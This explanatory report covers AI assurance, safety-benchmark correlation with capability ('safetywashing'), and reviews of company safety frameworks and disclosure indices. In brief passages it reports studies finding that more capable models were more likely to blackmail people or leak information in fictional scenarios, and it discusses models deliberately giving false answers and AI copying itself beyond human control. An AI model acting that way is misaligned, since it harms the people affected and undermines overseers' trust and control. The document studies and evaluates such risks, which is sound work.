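A firm that uses a model over the internet may not control when the model is updated. Many developers let business customers stay on a fixed version for a while, which gives them time to test the next one. But if the developer retires versions after six months, a customer whose assessment takes nine won't finish in time.

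### Why a firm can't inherit its supplier's test results

For example, a pharmacy might build a chatbot on a general-purpose model whose developer reports 30,000 tests with no harmful answers. The tests represent how the public uses the developer's own chatbot, and the developer concludes that the model gives harmful answers less than once in 10,000 times. If only 1% of the tests were about medicines, only 300 are relevant to the pharmacy, and the upper bound on the rate of harmful answers to its customers rises to 1 in 100. At 5,000 questions a day, the developer's evidence is compatible with up to 50 harmful answers daily.

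Littlewood and Strigini emphasise that a product's reliability depends on the environment in which it is used, and they knew of no way to test a program in one environment and predict its reliability in another. Besides changing the mix of questions, the pharmacy adds its own instructions, a database of medicines and perhaps a tool that lets the model place orders. Its customers may also be older or more ill than the developer's typical users, and an answer that is harmless to most people may be dangerous to someone who takes a blood thinner.

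Adding a filter may not make up for these uncertainties, because the model and the filter can fail on the same answers. For example, a subtle error about drug interactions may be hard for the model to avoid and for the filter to detect. If the model gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 times and the filter misses one harmful answer in 1,000, the combined failure rate is one in a million, provided the two fail independently. If the filter instead misses half of the harmful answers the model actually gives, the combined rate is 1 in 2,000, which is 500 times higher.

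Experiments with ordinary software found this kind of dependence. Engineers had separate teams write versions of the same program, hoping the versions would contain different mistakes. Littlewood and Strigini report that this improved reliability, but much less than if the versions had failed independently. The teams made similar errors, and some inputs were harder for every version. Two AI systems that learned from similar data could well share even more weaknesses.

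Companies also have no agreed way to divide assurance work among themselves. Ziosi and colleagues find that frontier AI makes it harder to distinguish a system's producers from its users, because customers adapt models for their own purposes. One proposal is an AI "bill of materials", which lists a product's components, but there is still no standard method for listing these dependencies or for stating who is responsible where two components meet. For example, a developer may assume that its customer will check medical answers, while the customer assumes that the developer has already done so.

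The developer's results can still help the pharmacy rule out an obviously unsuitable model and find weaknesses that need more testing. To support its own claim, the pharmacy has to define the questions its chatbot will answer, collect a representative sample of them and test the complete product. This is expensive for a small firm, and RAi UK lists the cost of audits and the shortage of expertise among the main barriers to adoption.

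### Missing science, poor fit and poor practice

Better science would remove only some of the obstacles. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi and colleagues classify each unsolved problem by its cause. Some problems persist because scientists and engineers haven't agreed on an answer, others because AI doesn't fit established risk management or the companies' new practices conflict with it, and the rest because people broadly know what to do but don't do it well. The table gives examples from the stages in which a developer analyses a risk and decides whether to accept it.

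| Cause of the problem | Risk analysis | Risk evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| No scientific or technical consensus | How to keep capability tests valid and reproducible as models improve | None listed |
| Poor fit with established risk management | How to combine tests, usage data, incident reports and uplift studies into one estimate | How to judge a model's total risk when some harms are hard to measure |
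| Poor implementation | How to encourage thorough monitoring after release | How to get companies to apply risk limits consistently |

Of the 15 problems in these two stages, five come from a lack of consensus, six from a poor fit and four from poor implementation. The count is only a rough guide, since some problems are much bigger than others and Ziosi and colleagues call their list illustrative. But it suggests that a research breakthrough in testing would leave many unsolved.

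The lack of consensus is most obvious in risk models. Nuclear engineers draw fault trees, which trace an accident back to its possible causes, and event trees, which follow a fault forward to its possible consequences. They can often estimate the probability of each branch from experience with pumps and valves. AI researchers have begun to adapt these methods, for example by estimating how much a model lowers the cost of each step in a cyberattack. A loss of human control over AI has no historical cases to count, so estimates of its probability depend on expert opinion.

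Adding up risks is one area where established standards fit general-purpose AI poorly. These standards let a company accept a somewhat higher risk in one place if it reduces risk by at least as much elsewhere. This makes sense when the harms are comparable, such as deaths from two types of engine failure. It is much less clear how a developer should weigh fewer privacy violations against a higher chance of a biological attack. Ziosi and colleagues find that company frameworks usually consider each risk separately and say little about the total, so it isn't clear whether one unacceptable risk should stop a release.

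Safety margins are poorly implemented in AI. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers should leave room between the measured risk and the acceptable limit, in case testers didn't bring out the model's full ability, its abilities improve later or users get around the safeguards. Engineers have long used such margins, so a bridge designed for a 40-tonne load will normally hold more. But Ziosi and colleagues find that AI companies often leave them out. Developers could start including them now, although choosing their size would still require judgement.

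### Late standards and the postponement of European rules

European lawmakers ran into these difficulties when they tried to turn general duties into rules companies could follow. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, sets requirements for "high-risk" uses such as sorting job applicants or deciding who gets a loan. It requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, for example, but doesn't specify a test or a pass mark. Technical standards are supposed to fill in the details. A company that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to comply with the parts of the law the standard covers.

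In 2023 the European Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards for high-risk AI by April 2025. They missed the deadline, and much of the work was still unfinished in November 2025, when the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk duties, most of which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Without the standards, each company would have had to decide for itself what counted as accurate enough, and its assessor might have disagreed.

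The amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It delayed the duties for uses such as recruitment by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products that already have their own safety laws to 2 August 2028. The postponement was due partly to late standards, but some countries had also been slow to appoint the authorities that would enforce the law, and companies had lobbied for more time.

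The delay affects firms that build on general-purpose models, because a recruitment tool can be high-risk whether or not its maker trained the model. It doesn't cover the separate duties for developers of those models, which began to apply in August 2025. More time will help if the standards bodies use it to settle open questions, but they can't specify a reliable test until somebody has developed one.

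### Assurance already works for some narrow systems

Many people who work in AI assurance would object that "not ready" is too sweeping. Engineers in a factory need to know whether one system does one job well enough, not whether a model is safe in every possible use, and they have usable methods for answering that narrower question.

RAi UK reports significant progress with conventional machine-learning systems that have an "operational design domain", a description of the conditions the system is meant to work in. Suppose a factory uses a camera and a trained model to inspect welds. The engineers specify the metal, the lighting and the camera's distance, and collect 30,000 photographs of faulty welds that experts have checked. If the model catches the fault in every photograph, it probably misses fewer than 1 in 10,000 faulty welds under those conditions. The factory can leave the model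 unchanged, have a human inspect unclear cases and stop using the system if the lighting changes.

France's Confiance.ai programme brought industrial companies and research institutes together to develop methods of this kind and published them in a catalogue. RAi UK counts the programme among the successful projects but finds that moving such methods into large-scale industrial practice remains a significant challenge. RAi UK produced its paper in partnership with the European Trustworthy AI Association, which promotes AI that is "trustworthy by design", so neither organisation had an obvious reason to play down the programme's success.

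Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot, which published its results in 2025, tried system-level testing of generative AI. Sixteen specialist testing firms worked with 17 organisations in fields such as finance and health care, testing their finished applications instead of ranking the underlying models. Participants found that they first had to work out which failures mattered in each application, and that suitable test data seldom existed in advance. Checking an application's intermediate steps helped them locate faults, and AI graders were useful if people checked their judgements.

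The pilot showed that outside firms can test generative AI in real organisations and produce findings their clients can use, but not how often the tested systems would fail over years of use. The participants were volunteers, each pair designed its own tests, and there was no common pass mark for buyers to compare products.

The British government treats AI assurance as a market it can help develop. In *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), it estimated that 524 companies in the United Kingdom supplied AI assurance goods and services. In its *Trusted Third-Party AI Assurance Roadmap* (2025), it promised an £11 million innovation fund and work towards professional standards for assessors. The market shows that companies are willing to pay for assurance, but buyers still can't easily tell a thorough assessor from a careless one. The roadmap lists uncertain quality, a shortage of skills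 and poor access to information as obstacles to the market's growth.

A firm can make a general-purpose model easier to assess by giving it a narrow task. A hospital might let staff use a model only to summarise discharge letters, keep it on a fixed version and have a doctor check each summary. The hospital can then define an error, collect representative letters and measure how often the doctors miss a mistake. If staff start asking the same model for diagnoses, those measurements won't cover that use.

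## Can a safety score rise only because the model became more capable?

Developers often report that a new model has better safety scores than its predecessor. On many tests, a more capable model would score better even if nobody had done any new safety work. *Safetywashing*, which Ren and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2024, found that about half of the safety benchmarks it examined were closely linked to general capability.

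### How the study measured the link

The researchers tested 26 chat models and 27 base models, which haven't had the extra training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. All were open models from 2023 and 2024, such as Llama 3 and Mixtral. They ran each model on 12 benchmarks of general ability, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense.

The first step was to turn the 12 results into one capability score. The researchers rescaled the results so that every benchmark had the same average and the same spread, then added them up with a weight for each benchmark:

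capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

Here each z is a rescaled result and each w is a weight. Principal component analysis finds the weights that spread the models' combined scores as widely as possible, while keeping the overall size of the weights fixed. A benchmark tends to get more weight if the models that do well on it also do well on the others, whereas a plain average would weight all benchmarks equally. Among the chat models, Mixtral 8x22B had the highest combined score, 4.85, and the smallest Qwen model had the lowest, −7.56.

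This single score captured 70.8% of the variation in the chat models' results. A plain average would probably lead to similar conclusions, adamk wrote in a comment on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (2024), a LessWrong post adamk wrote with Ren and colleagues.

The second step was to rank the models by capability, rank them again by their score on a safety benchmark, and compare the two orders. Spearman's correlation does this with the difference d between each model's two ranks, where n is the number of models:

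correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1))

If five models rank in the same order both times, the correlation is 100%. If two neighbours swap places, it is 90%, and if the order is reversed, it is −100%. Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 40% as low. For comparison, they cite a correlation of 81.5% between the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams. Their capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another.

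### Results by area

The table gives the 2024 results for chat models. A positive figure means that more capable models tended to get better safety scores.

| What the benchmark is meant to measure | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Scalable oversight | QuALITY | 88.8% |
| Scalable oversight | GPQA | 77.7% |
| Knowledge of moral norms | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Resistance to misleading text | ANLI | 81.5% |
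| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Giving answers people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Avoiding discrimination in decisions | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
| Avoiding stereotypes | CrowS-Pairs | 28.5% |
| Resistance to jailbreaks | Three attack methods | −28.4% to −42.8% |
| Ethical behaviour in text adventure games | MACHIAVELLI | −49.9% |
| Not simply agreeing with the user | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
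| Lack of weapons-related knowledge | WMDP | −81.1% to −87.5% |

Scalable oversight means supervising AI systems whose work people can't fully check themselves. Researchers run oversight experiments with GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and QuALITY, a test of understanding long passages. But when a model answers these questions on its own, its score measures knowledge and reading ability, not how well a person could supervise it.

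Two versions of the same test can correlate very differently with capability. On BBQ, a test for social bias, the correlation is −37.3% when the questions are ambiguous. It is 76.8% when the passage supplies the missing information, because the test then mostly measures reading comprehension. BBQ includes the second version for comparison, but Ren and colleagues report that Google DeepMind used it as a safety measure for its Gemma models.

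### A ten-point gain that capability mostly explains

In this invented example, a company plots the safety scores of its older models against their capability scores and finds that a straight line fits well:

expected safety score = 50 + 6 × capability score

It then compares three models:

| Invented model | Capability score | Expected safety score | Actual safety score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
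| Old model | 1.0 | 56 | 56 | 0 |
| New model | 2.5 | 65 | 66 | +1 |
| Old model with extra safety training | 1.0 | 56 | 64 | +8 |

The new model scores ten points higher than the old one, but its greater capability predicts nine of those points. If models typically score two points above or below what their capability predicts, the remaining point could be chance. Extra safety training raised the old model's score by eight points, and capability explains none of that gain.

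A correlation alone couldn't have produced this table, because it doesn't show how much the safety score rises with each unit of capability. The commenter nostalgebraist raised this point under the LessWrong post, and adamk largely agreed. If each unit of capability added only half a point to the safety score, the new model's greater capability would explain less than one of its ten points, even with a correlation of 100%.

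### How a formula can mix accuracy with safety

Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right 70% of the time when its stated confidence is 70%. Calibration matters for safety because people need to know when to doubt an answer.

One common measure is the Brier score, where lower is better. For a model that always states the same confidence, a simplified version is:

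Brier score = (accuracy − confidence)² + accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

Only the first part measures calibration. A model that is right 60% of the time and answers with 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated, and it scores 0.24. A model that is right 90% of the time but answers with 99% confidence is overconfident, yet its score is better (lower), at about 0.10.

In Ren and colleagues' tests of chat models, calibration measured by the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a measure based only on the first part of the formula. The Brier score is still useful for comparing two calibration methods on the same model, where accuracy may hardly change. It is misleading when a company uses it to compare a new model with an older, less accurate one.

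### Evidence from newer models

Studies of newer models have checked the general idea with other safety tests and other measures of capability, but they have not repeated the 2024 calculation. The closest follow-up, *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026), ran four safety benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. It measured capability with MMLU and GPQA. Ren and colleagues had found GPQA in use for oversight research, but by then it had become a common measure of capability.

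The strength of the link depended on the scoring method. In R-Judge, a model reads records of what an AI agent did and decides whether each one is unsafe. The correlation with MMLU was 71% for balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to safe and unsafe records, but only 16% for the share of safe records that the model correctly called safe. R-Judge's official score was also flawed, because a program that answered "unsafe" every time would have scored 0.690, higher than five of the 21 real models.

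The correlation also depended on which models were compared. Across 21 models, more capable ones were more likely to blackmail people or leak information in fictional scenarios, with a correlation of −44% between capability and good behaviour. When Wang and colleagues expanded the set to 40 models, the correlation weakened to −16%, though the change could be due to chance. Among models from the same company, the correlation was positive for some companies and negative for others, and averaged close to zero.

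The 2024 figures are also imprecise. By a standard approximation, a measured correlation of 30% across 26 independent models is compatible with anything from about −10% to 60%, and one of 80% with about 60% to 90%. Eight of the 26 chat models belonged to the same Qwen series, so the models weren't fully independent. The strongest correlations are therefore fairly secure, but some of the benchmarks in the "low" group might belong in the middle.

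Two other studies found little connection between capability and safe behaviour. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures models' propensity for dangerous behaviour in areas such as cybersecurity, found a correlation of about 10% between safety and a model's rating on LMArena, a public leaderboard based on users' preferences. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026) scored 15 models on scenarios about human rights. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 points lower on avoiding harm. GPT-6.1 Sol had the highest capability score but was barely safer than Kimi K2.6, which scored 1.06 points lower on capability.

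These results are consistent with the 2024 study, in which knowledge of ethics rose with capability but ethical behaviour in the games did not. The newer studies mostly test behaviour, so they suggest that developers can't count on greater capability to improve it. They provide much less evidence about whether scores on today's question-and-answer tests still correlate with capability as closely as they did in 2024.

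### Capability can make a system safer

One objection is that a safety gain is worth having whatever its cause. If a more capable chatbot gives fewer false medical answers, its users are safer whether or not the developer had a safety team.

adamk and colleagues accept that some safety properties improve with capability. They argue that these problems will shrink anyway as developers build better models, so safety researchers should concentrate on the ones that won't. They would even like to see training methods that link as many safety properties as possible to capability. *The Sweet Lesson*, a forum post, makes a related case for safety methods that improve with more computing power. One of its examples is a debate between AI assistants, designed so that a longer debate gives people more confidence in the result.

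If safety scores rise closely with capability, users may benefit, but the correlation is poor evidence of the developer's safety work. It can also arise because the test misses cases where a more capable model isn't safer. For example, a test of factual questions won't detect a model that can answer correctly but deliberately gives false answers when it has an incentive to.

Another defence of capability-linked tests is that researchers can use them properly by comparing methods on the same model. Ren and colleagues reply that such norms tend to erode. Early research on how well image models handled corrupted pictures used measures that controlled for capability, but later work drifted towards measures that did not. Ren and colleagues therefore prefer tests designed to remove the influence of capability, which do not rely on researchers following a norm.

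### Correlation and cause

Capability and safety scores could also rise together because developers do more work on both in newer models. The commenter shash42 raised this objection and added that researchers could lower a safety benchmark's correlation with capability by choosing more models with extra safety training. adamk agreed that the correlations don't show cause and that they depend on which models and capability tests researchers choose. He thought the method made most sense for models trained in similar ways.

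The base models provide a partial check because they hadn't had the later training that makes a chat model safer. Among them, the correlation with capability was still 90.5% for QuALITY and 69.7% for TruthfulQA, so that training can't be the main explanation for those two results. For resistance to jailbreaks written by people, the correlation with capability was −79.2% among base models and −31.4% among chat models. The later training probably weakened this correlation.

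Combining different groups can also create a misleading correlation. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) tested ten models in ten languages and found a correlation of −47% between general ability and the success rate of attacks. Subtracting each model's and each language's average reduced the correlation to −3%. This correction removes differences between models, which are what Ren and colleagues measured, so it doesn't refute their results. But it shows that models weren't noticeably harder to attack in the languages where they did unusually well.

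The same problem affects the invented example. The older models on the company's line also had safety training, so the line reflects past safety work as well as capability. Suppose the new model would have scored 58 without its safety training. The training then added eight points, even though the final score of 66 is almost exactly what the line predicts. A score close to the line therefore doesn't prove that the developer neglected safety.

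### When greater capability lowers the score

Some hazards grow with capability, so the direction of the correlation matters. More capable models had more of the weapons-related knowledge that WMDP measures, so their safety scores on it were lower. A new model could become both more truthful and more useful to an attacker. A company that reported only the gain in truthfulness would mislead people about the overall risk.

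When greater capability tends to lower a model's score on a safety test, keeping the score unchanged can be an achievement. If the expected drop is nine points and the score falls by only two, the developer has offset seven points of the decline.

A weak model can also look safe because it is incompetent. AgentHarm, one of the benchmarks in Wang and colleagues' study, measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so an agent that tries and fails gets a better safety score than one that succeeds. If a later version becomes better at the task but no more willing to do it, its safety score will fall.

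A low correlation with capability doesn't make a safety test good, either. Random scores would have a correlation near zero, and so might scores on a saturated test, where many models get the top score. When Wang and colleagues used a single jailbreak prompt, 11 of 22 models refused every request, so the researchers had to add two more prompts to remove this ceiling.

### What a developer would have to report

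A developer would have to publish more than the old and new scores to show that greater capability doesn't fully explain a safety gain. Ren and colleagues recommend that every new safety test come with its capability correlation, and that researchers recheck it as training methods change. Readers also need to know which models the developer included in the correlation and how strong it is within the developer's own model family.

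The developer should then state how much improvement it expected from capability alone, with a margin of error. In the invented example, it would report that the score rose from 56 to 66, that it expected 65 from capability alone, and that scores normally vary by two points. It should separately list hazards that grow with capability, so that a gain in truthfulness can't hide a loss elsewhere. For tests that sort cases into safe and unsafe, Wang and colleagues recommend publishing the number of each kind of error, which would expose a model that calls everything unsafe.

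The most direct evidence would come from training the same base model with and without the new safety method, then testing both versions for safety and capability. In the example, the two versions would score 66 and 58 for safety, an eight-point difference that did not show up in the comparison with older models. Targeted training can have such an effect. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, reports that safety fine-tuning reduced agents' vulnerability by substantially more than general gains in capability would predict.

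Building a leading model twice would be extremely expensive, but developers usually add much of the safety training after the most expensive stage. They could make two versions from that point, or run the comparison on a smaller model and say that the result may not apply to the large one.

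## How much technical evidence do published safety frameworks and reports contain?

Safety frameworks and reports usually cover a developer's procedures much more than its test results. Reviewers who scored these documents found few measurable risk limits and little independent testing. But the reviews mostly measure what companies disclose or promise, so a low score can mean that a company does little safety work or that it publishes little about the work it does.

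### What an outsider needs to check one claim

Suppose a company writes in a system card that its model gave no useful help with biological weapons in 400 tests. Kaur proposes a template of facts to publish alongside such a result. *EvalCards* (2025) adds practical details, such as the prompt set-up and the languages the testers used. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) also covers whether the developer tested the version it released and whether it left any tests unreported. The table applies these requests to the invented claim and adds the question of who judged the answers.

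| What a reader needs to know | What the invented claim gives |
|---|---|
| What the tests asked, and which attacker they represent | Only the general topic |
| How hard the testers tried | Nothing |
| How many tests were independent | 400 tests, some of which may be near-copies |
| How often the same tests expose a model known to be harmful | Nothing |
| What result would have changed the decision | Nothing |
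| Who judged the answers, and how often they make mistakes | Nothing |
| Whether this was the released version | Nothing |

The missing facts can reverse the conclusion. If the 400 prompts are really 40 requests, each worded in ten ways, they provide less evidence than 400 separate requests would. Kaur's template corrects for this with the formula:

effective sample size = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Here n is the number of prompts, m is the number of wordings per request, and ρ measures how similar the results are for different wordings of the same request, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). If ρ is 0.5, the 400 prompts provide as much information as 400 / 5.5 ≈ 73 independent ones.

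Now suppose each prompt has a 1% chance of drawing a harmful answer from a dangerous model and a 0.1% chance with an acceptable one. A clean result lowers the odds that the model is dangerous by this factor:

(0.999 / 0.990)^(number of independent prompts)

The factor is about 37 with 400 independent prompts but only about 1.9 with 73. The second figure is approximate because 73 isn't an actual count of tests.

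The required factor depends on the stakes. Suppose the company thinks releasing a dangerous model would be 100 times as bad as holding back a harmless one, and before the tests it put the odds of danger at 1 to 9. It then needs a factor above 100 × 1/9, or about 11. The 400 tests justify a release if they were independent, but not if they were 40 requests in ten wordings each, and readers can't tell from the system card which they were.

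Kaur argues that developers who run a test already have the data needed to fill in the template, and that a preliminary review of public documents suggests they publish much less than the template requires. The first claim may understate the work involved, because a developer that has never tried its prompts on a model known to be harmful would have to run a new experiment. Still, researchers can publish most of this information, as Hong and colleagues did for their 2025 trial of novices in a biology laboratory.

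### Twelve safety frameworks scored against 65 criteria

Safety frameworks are written before the tests, so they contain commitments instead of results. A useful framework would state in advance which result would lead the company to add safeguards or stop. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) checked how far 12 companies' frameworks do this. They work at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates how AI companies manage risk.

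The 65 scoring criteria come from proposals that adapt risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power to AI. One criterion asks whether a company states the maximum risk it will accept from each danger, for example as a number of deaths for biological weapons or as economic damage for cyberattacks. Frameworks could score from 0% (no mention) to 100% (the highest possible standard) on each criterion, and commitments worded as "we may consider" scored lower than those worded as "we will". One researcher scored risk identification, analysis and treatment, another scored governance, and two more reviewed all 780 scores.

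The median framework scored 18%. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, often because it used words such as "severe" without a measurable condition. None committed to a process for finding unknown kinds of risk, and none published probabilities or severity scores for the risks it had identified. Meta did better than most at describing how harm could happen, with scenarios such as an automated attack on a company network that has up-to-date software and strong login protection.

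Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if it matched the best existing framework for each criterion. It would score 54%, three times the median. On governance, which covers matters such as audits and who makes decisions, it would score 75%, compared with a median of 20%, so companies could improve their governance considerably by copying one another. On risk analysis and evaluation, it would score only 39%, which suggests that good methods are scarcer there.

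These scores are weak evidence of how many tests a company ran, because Stelling and colleagues deliberately left out system cards and research papers. They also scored whether a framework describes a process, not how good the process is. A company could score well for clearly defined thresholds even if they were too high to catch a dangerous model. Stelling and colleagues call their criteria aspirational and say low scores may be natural in such a young field.

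### MIRI's case that the frameworks imply too much confidence

*Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* (Collman, Rogero and Brewer, April 2025) examines five companies' frameworks and argues that developers claim to understand the risks better than they do. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that warns of human extinction from AI, published the paper, but the three writers were speaking for themselves and not for the institute as a whole.

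Collman and colleagues start from the idea that a company should estimate the total risk it creates and stop if that risk exceeds the expected benefits. The five frameworks they examined instead list foreseeable dangers, test for them and add safeguards when a model reaches a threshold. This approach is sufficient only if the list is complete and the tests are reliable. Collman and colleagues reject both assumptions, because nobody can know that the list is complete and a model may be able to do more than a test shows. They found that none of the frameworks allowed adequately for tests that miss a danger.

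Collman and colleagues' clearest example is from Anthropic's framework of March 2025. Anthropic promised to make a compelling case that none of the dangers it left untested posed a substantial risk. The same document left out highly persuasive AI because the company did not yet understand it well enough. They argue that a company can justify leaving out a danger by showing that it is unlikely, but not by saying that it is poorly understood.

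Suppose a company estimates that each of four listed dangers carries a remaining risk of 0.5%, or about 2% in total. If dangers missing from the list account for half of all the risk, the true total is about 4%. If the company's framework includes no estimate of the missing share, readers can't tell whether the total is 2%, 4% or 20%.

Collman and colleagues want companies to publish and explain numerical estimates of the total risk, the reliability of their safeguards and the risk they are willing to accept. They argue that even a guess is worth publishing because others can criticise and improve it, and that leaving it out amounts to assuming that every unlisted risk is small. They are right about that assumption, but a precise-looking number can also create unjustified confidence if readers forget how little evidence supports it.

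One partial defence in the developers' documents is that the science doesn't yet support firmer commitments. OpenAI conceded in its December 2023 framework that research on catastrophic AI risks "has fallen far short of where we need to be", and promised to keep searching for unknown dangers. Google DeepMind set alert thresholds meant to warn it before a model reached a dangerous level. Cohere excluded AI that acts or copies itself without human control, arguing that studies of this danger often lack clear theories and tested methods.

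Companies have since replaced some of the documents that Collman and colleagues criticised, but Stelling and colleagues reviewed several later versions and still found no probability estimates. Anthropic did judge unknown severe misalignment "very unlikely" in its August 2026 risk report. This is closer to what Collman and colleagues ask for, although readers have to guess what probability that means.

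### The AI Safety Index of summer 2026

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers companies' tests as well as their promises. The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 and organised it under 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts graded the areas that matched their expertise, and the institute averaged their grades on the American scale, where an A is 4.0 and an F is 0.

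No company scored above a C+. Anthropic came first with 2.66, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. Meta scored 1.32. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each scored just under 0.9, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

Risk assessment is the area closest to technical evidence, and the three leading companies each received a C+ for it. The experts credited them with documented tests, including tests of model versions without the usual training to refuse harmful requests. But none of the nine companies had run a human uplift trial on its flagship model in the index, and almost none had obtained a genuinely independent review of its safety tests. Only OpenAI disclosed the timing of outside testing relative to its own use of a model. It said that outsiders finished testing only after staff had used the model widely for some time.

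The institute could not check the companies' claims and had to assume that their official reports were true. Only five of the nine companies answered its survey.

### Disclosure about models and agents

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) measured how much ten developers disclosed about their models, including their training data, the labour behind it and the computing power used. On average, the developers met 62% of the index's disclosure requirements for capabilities, but only 24% of those for risks and 26% of those for measures to reduce risks.

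Companies scored an average of 40.69 out of 100 in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), down from 58 in 2024. The index team designed new indicators for the 2025 edition, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that companies became more secretive. IBM scored 95, while the other 12 companies averaged about 36.

The team behind the index contacted 23 companies, but only seven prepared their own reports, so the team wrote six more. A company that explains itself well may therefore have an advantage over one whose disclosures outsiders have to find. The index also covers much more than safety, so a developer could raise its score by describing its training data without publishing any new safety tests.

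The lack of safety information is more serious for AI agents, which can buy things, send messages or change files. An agent's tools and memory can create dangers that don't appear in a test of the underlying model. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) collected information on 30 widely used agents, including chat assistants, web browsers and business software. The researchers used public information up to the end of 2025 and wrote to the developers.

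Researchers looked for 45 facts about each of 30 AI agents, 1,350 in all, and found no public information on 198 of them. The missing facts were concentrated in safety and in how agents interact with their surroundings. According to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, developers disclosed no internal safety results for 25 of the agents and no outside test results for 23. Developers disclosed a safety evaluation of the agent itself for only four of the 13 agents that the researchers judged highly autonomous.

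Developers also left out more of the safety information for browser agents (64%) than for chat agents (43%). The public therefore knows least about the safety of browser agents, even though they operate with the least human control.

Leon Staufer, who led the 2025 index, said many developers concentrate on the language model and disclose little about the agent built on it. He called the imbalance between information on capabilities and safety "a weaker form of safety washing". Developers may have run the tests that the index found missing, but customers choosing between agents can't use unpublished results.

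### The Hiroshima reporting framework

The G7 has tried to get companies to disclose more through a voluntary questionnaire. It grew out of the Hiroshima AI Process, which Japan started in 2023 when it led the G7. The OECD runs the scheme and published the first answers in 2025.

The original version of the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* had 39 questions on risk assessment, security, public reporting, governance, labelling of AI-generated content, safety research and social benefits. It asked whether a company used "quantitative and/or qualitative risk evaluation metrics" and with what caveats. It did not ask for test scores or failure rates, so a company could answer every question fully without giving any results. The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* estimated that the original form took three to four hours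 to complete and told organisations to leave out confidential data.

*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), written for the Brookings Institution, an American research institute, reviews the 24 reports submitted by late November 2025. It also draws on a survey of 110 people and interviews with some of those involved. Nine of the reports came from Japan and seven from the United States. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI took part, as did small consultancies and a South Korean school. Meta and Mistral AI had helped develop the questionnaire, but neither submitted any of the 24 reports.

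The reports were hard to compare. Thirteen organisations described company-wide policies, ten combined policies with information about particular models, and one concentrated on its models. Some wrote as developers of AI and others as users. Anthropic's report was 10 pages long, OpenAI's 30 and Microsoft's 60, according to a table by Bogen and colleagues. Length is a poor guide to detail, because some organisations linked to other documents instead of answering. The linked pages can also change later.

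The answers were also hard to check. Most organisations didn't clearly separate what they already did from what they planned. They described red-teaming and safety tests but rarely gave error rates or benchmark results. Bogen and colleagues blame both the companies and the questions, many of which asked only whether an organisation did something. They also noticed that developers under intense public scrutiny sometimes gave less detail, despite having the means to give more.

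OECD staff check that an organisation is eligible, has answered every question and has provided working links, but the OECD says they "will not assess or verify the substance of submissions". A listing in the scheme is not an endorsement or a certificate. The OECD may remove an organisation that has acted against its own report, but only if someone discovers this.

The scheme has still been useful, partly to the companies themselves. For *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework*, Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi (2025) interviewed people from 11 of the first 19 organisations, most of whom had written their organisation's answers. Many said the work had improved coordination between departments. Others wanted to reassure customers or show governments that they were ready for regulation. A company can get all of these benefits without publishing a test result.

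Some participants also resisted stricter comparison, objecting strongly when Ema and colleagues presented a sample ranking at a meeting. The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting* records the argument that a ranking could penalise honesty and discourage participation. This is a reasonable worry in a voluntary scheme, where a company that admits a weakness could rank below one that says nothing. Without a ranking, however, customers get less help in choosing between suppliers.

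The OECD (2026) released a second version on 28 May 2026. It has different questions for model developers, application developers and users, offers a simpler form and takes account of AI agents. More than 50 organisations promised to complete it, including Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The OECD says in its press release that participants provide "comparable information". Separate questions for each role should make the answers more comparable than they were in the first round. But they don't solve the problem of verification, and the OECD's guidance for the pilot of the new version still rules out checks on substance.

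### How much the scores depend on the scorers

A company's safety ranking can depend on how much weight reviewers give each part of its safety work. Stelling and colleagues weighted risk identification, risk analysis, risk treatment and governance equally. The table shows how some of their scores change when governance is left out, next to the Future of Life Institute's overall scores.

| Company | Framework score | Framework score without governance | AI Safety Index (out of 4.3) |
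|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 29% | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 33% | 33% | 2.28 |
| G42 | 24% | 20% | not included |
| Meta | 21% | 23% | 1.32 |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 23% | 2.01 |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 0.65 |

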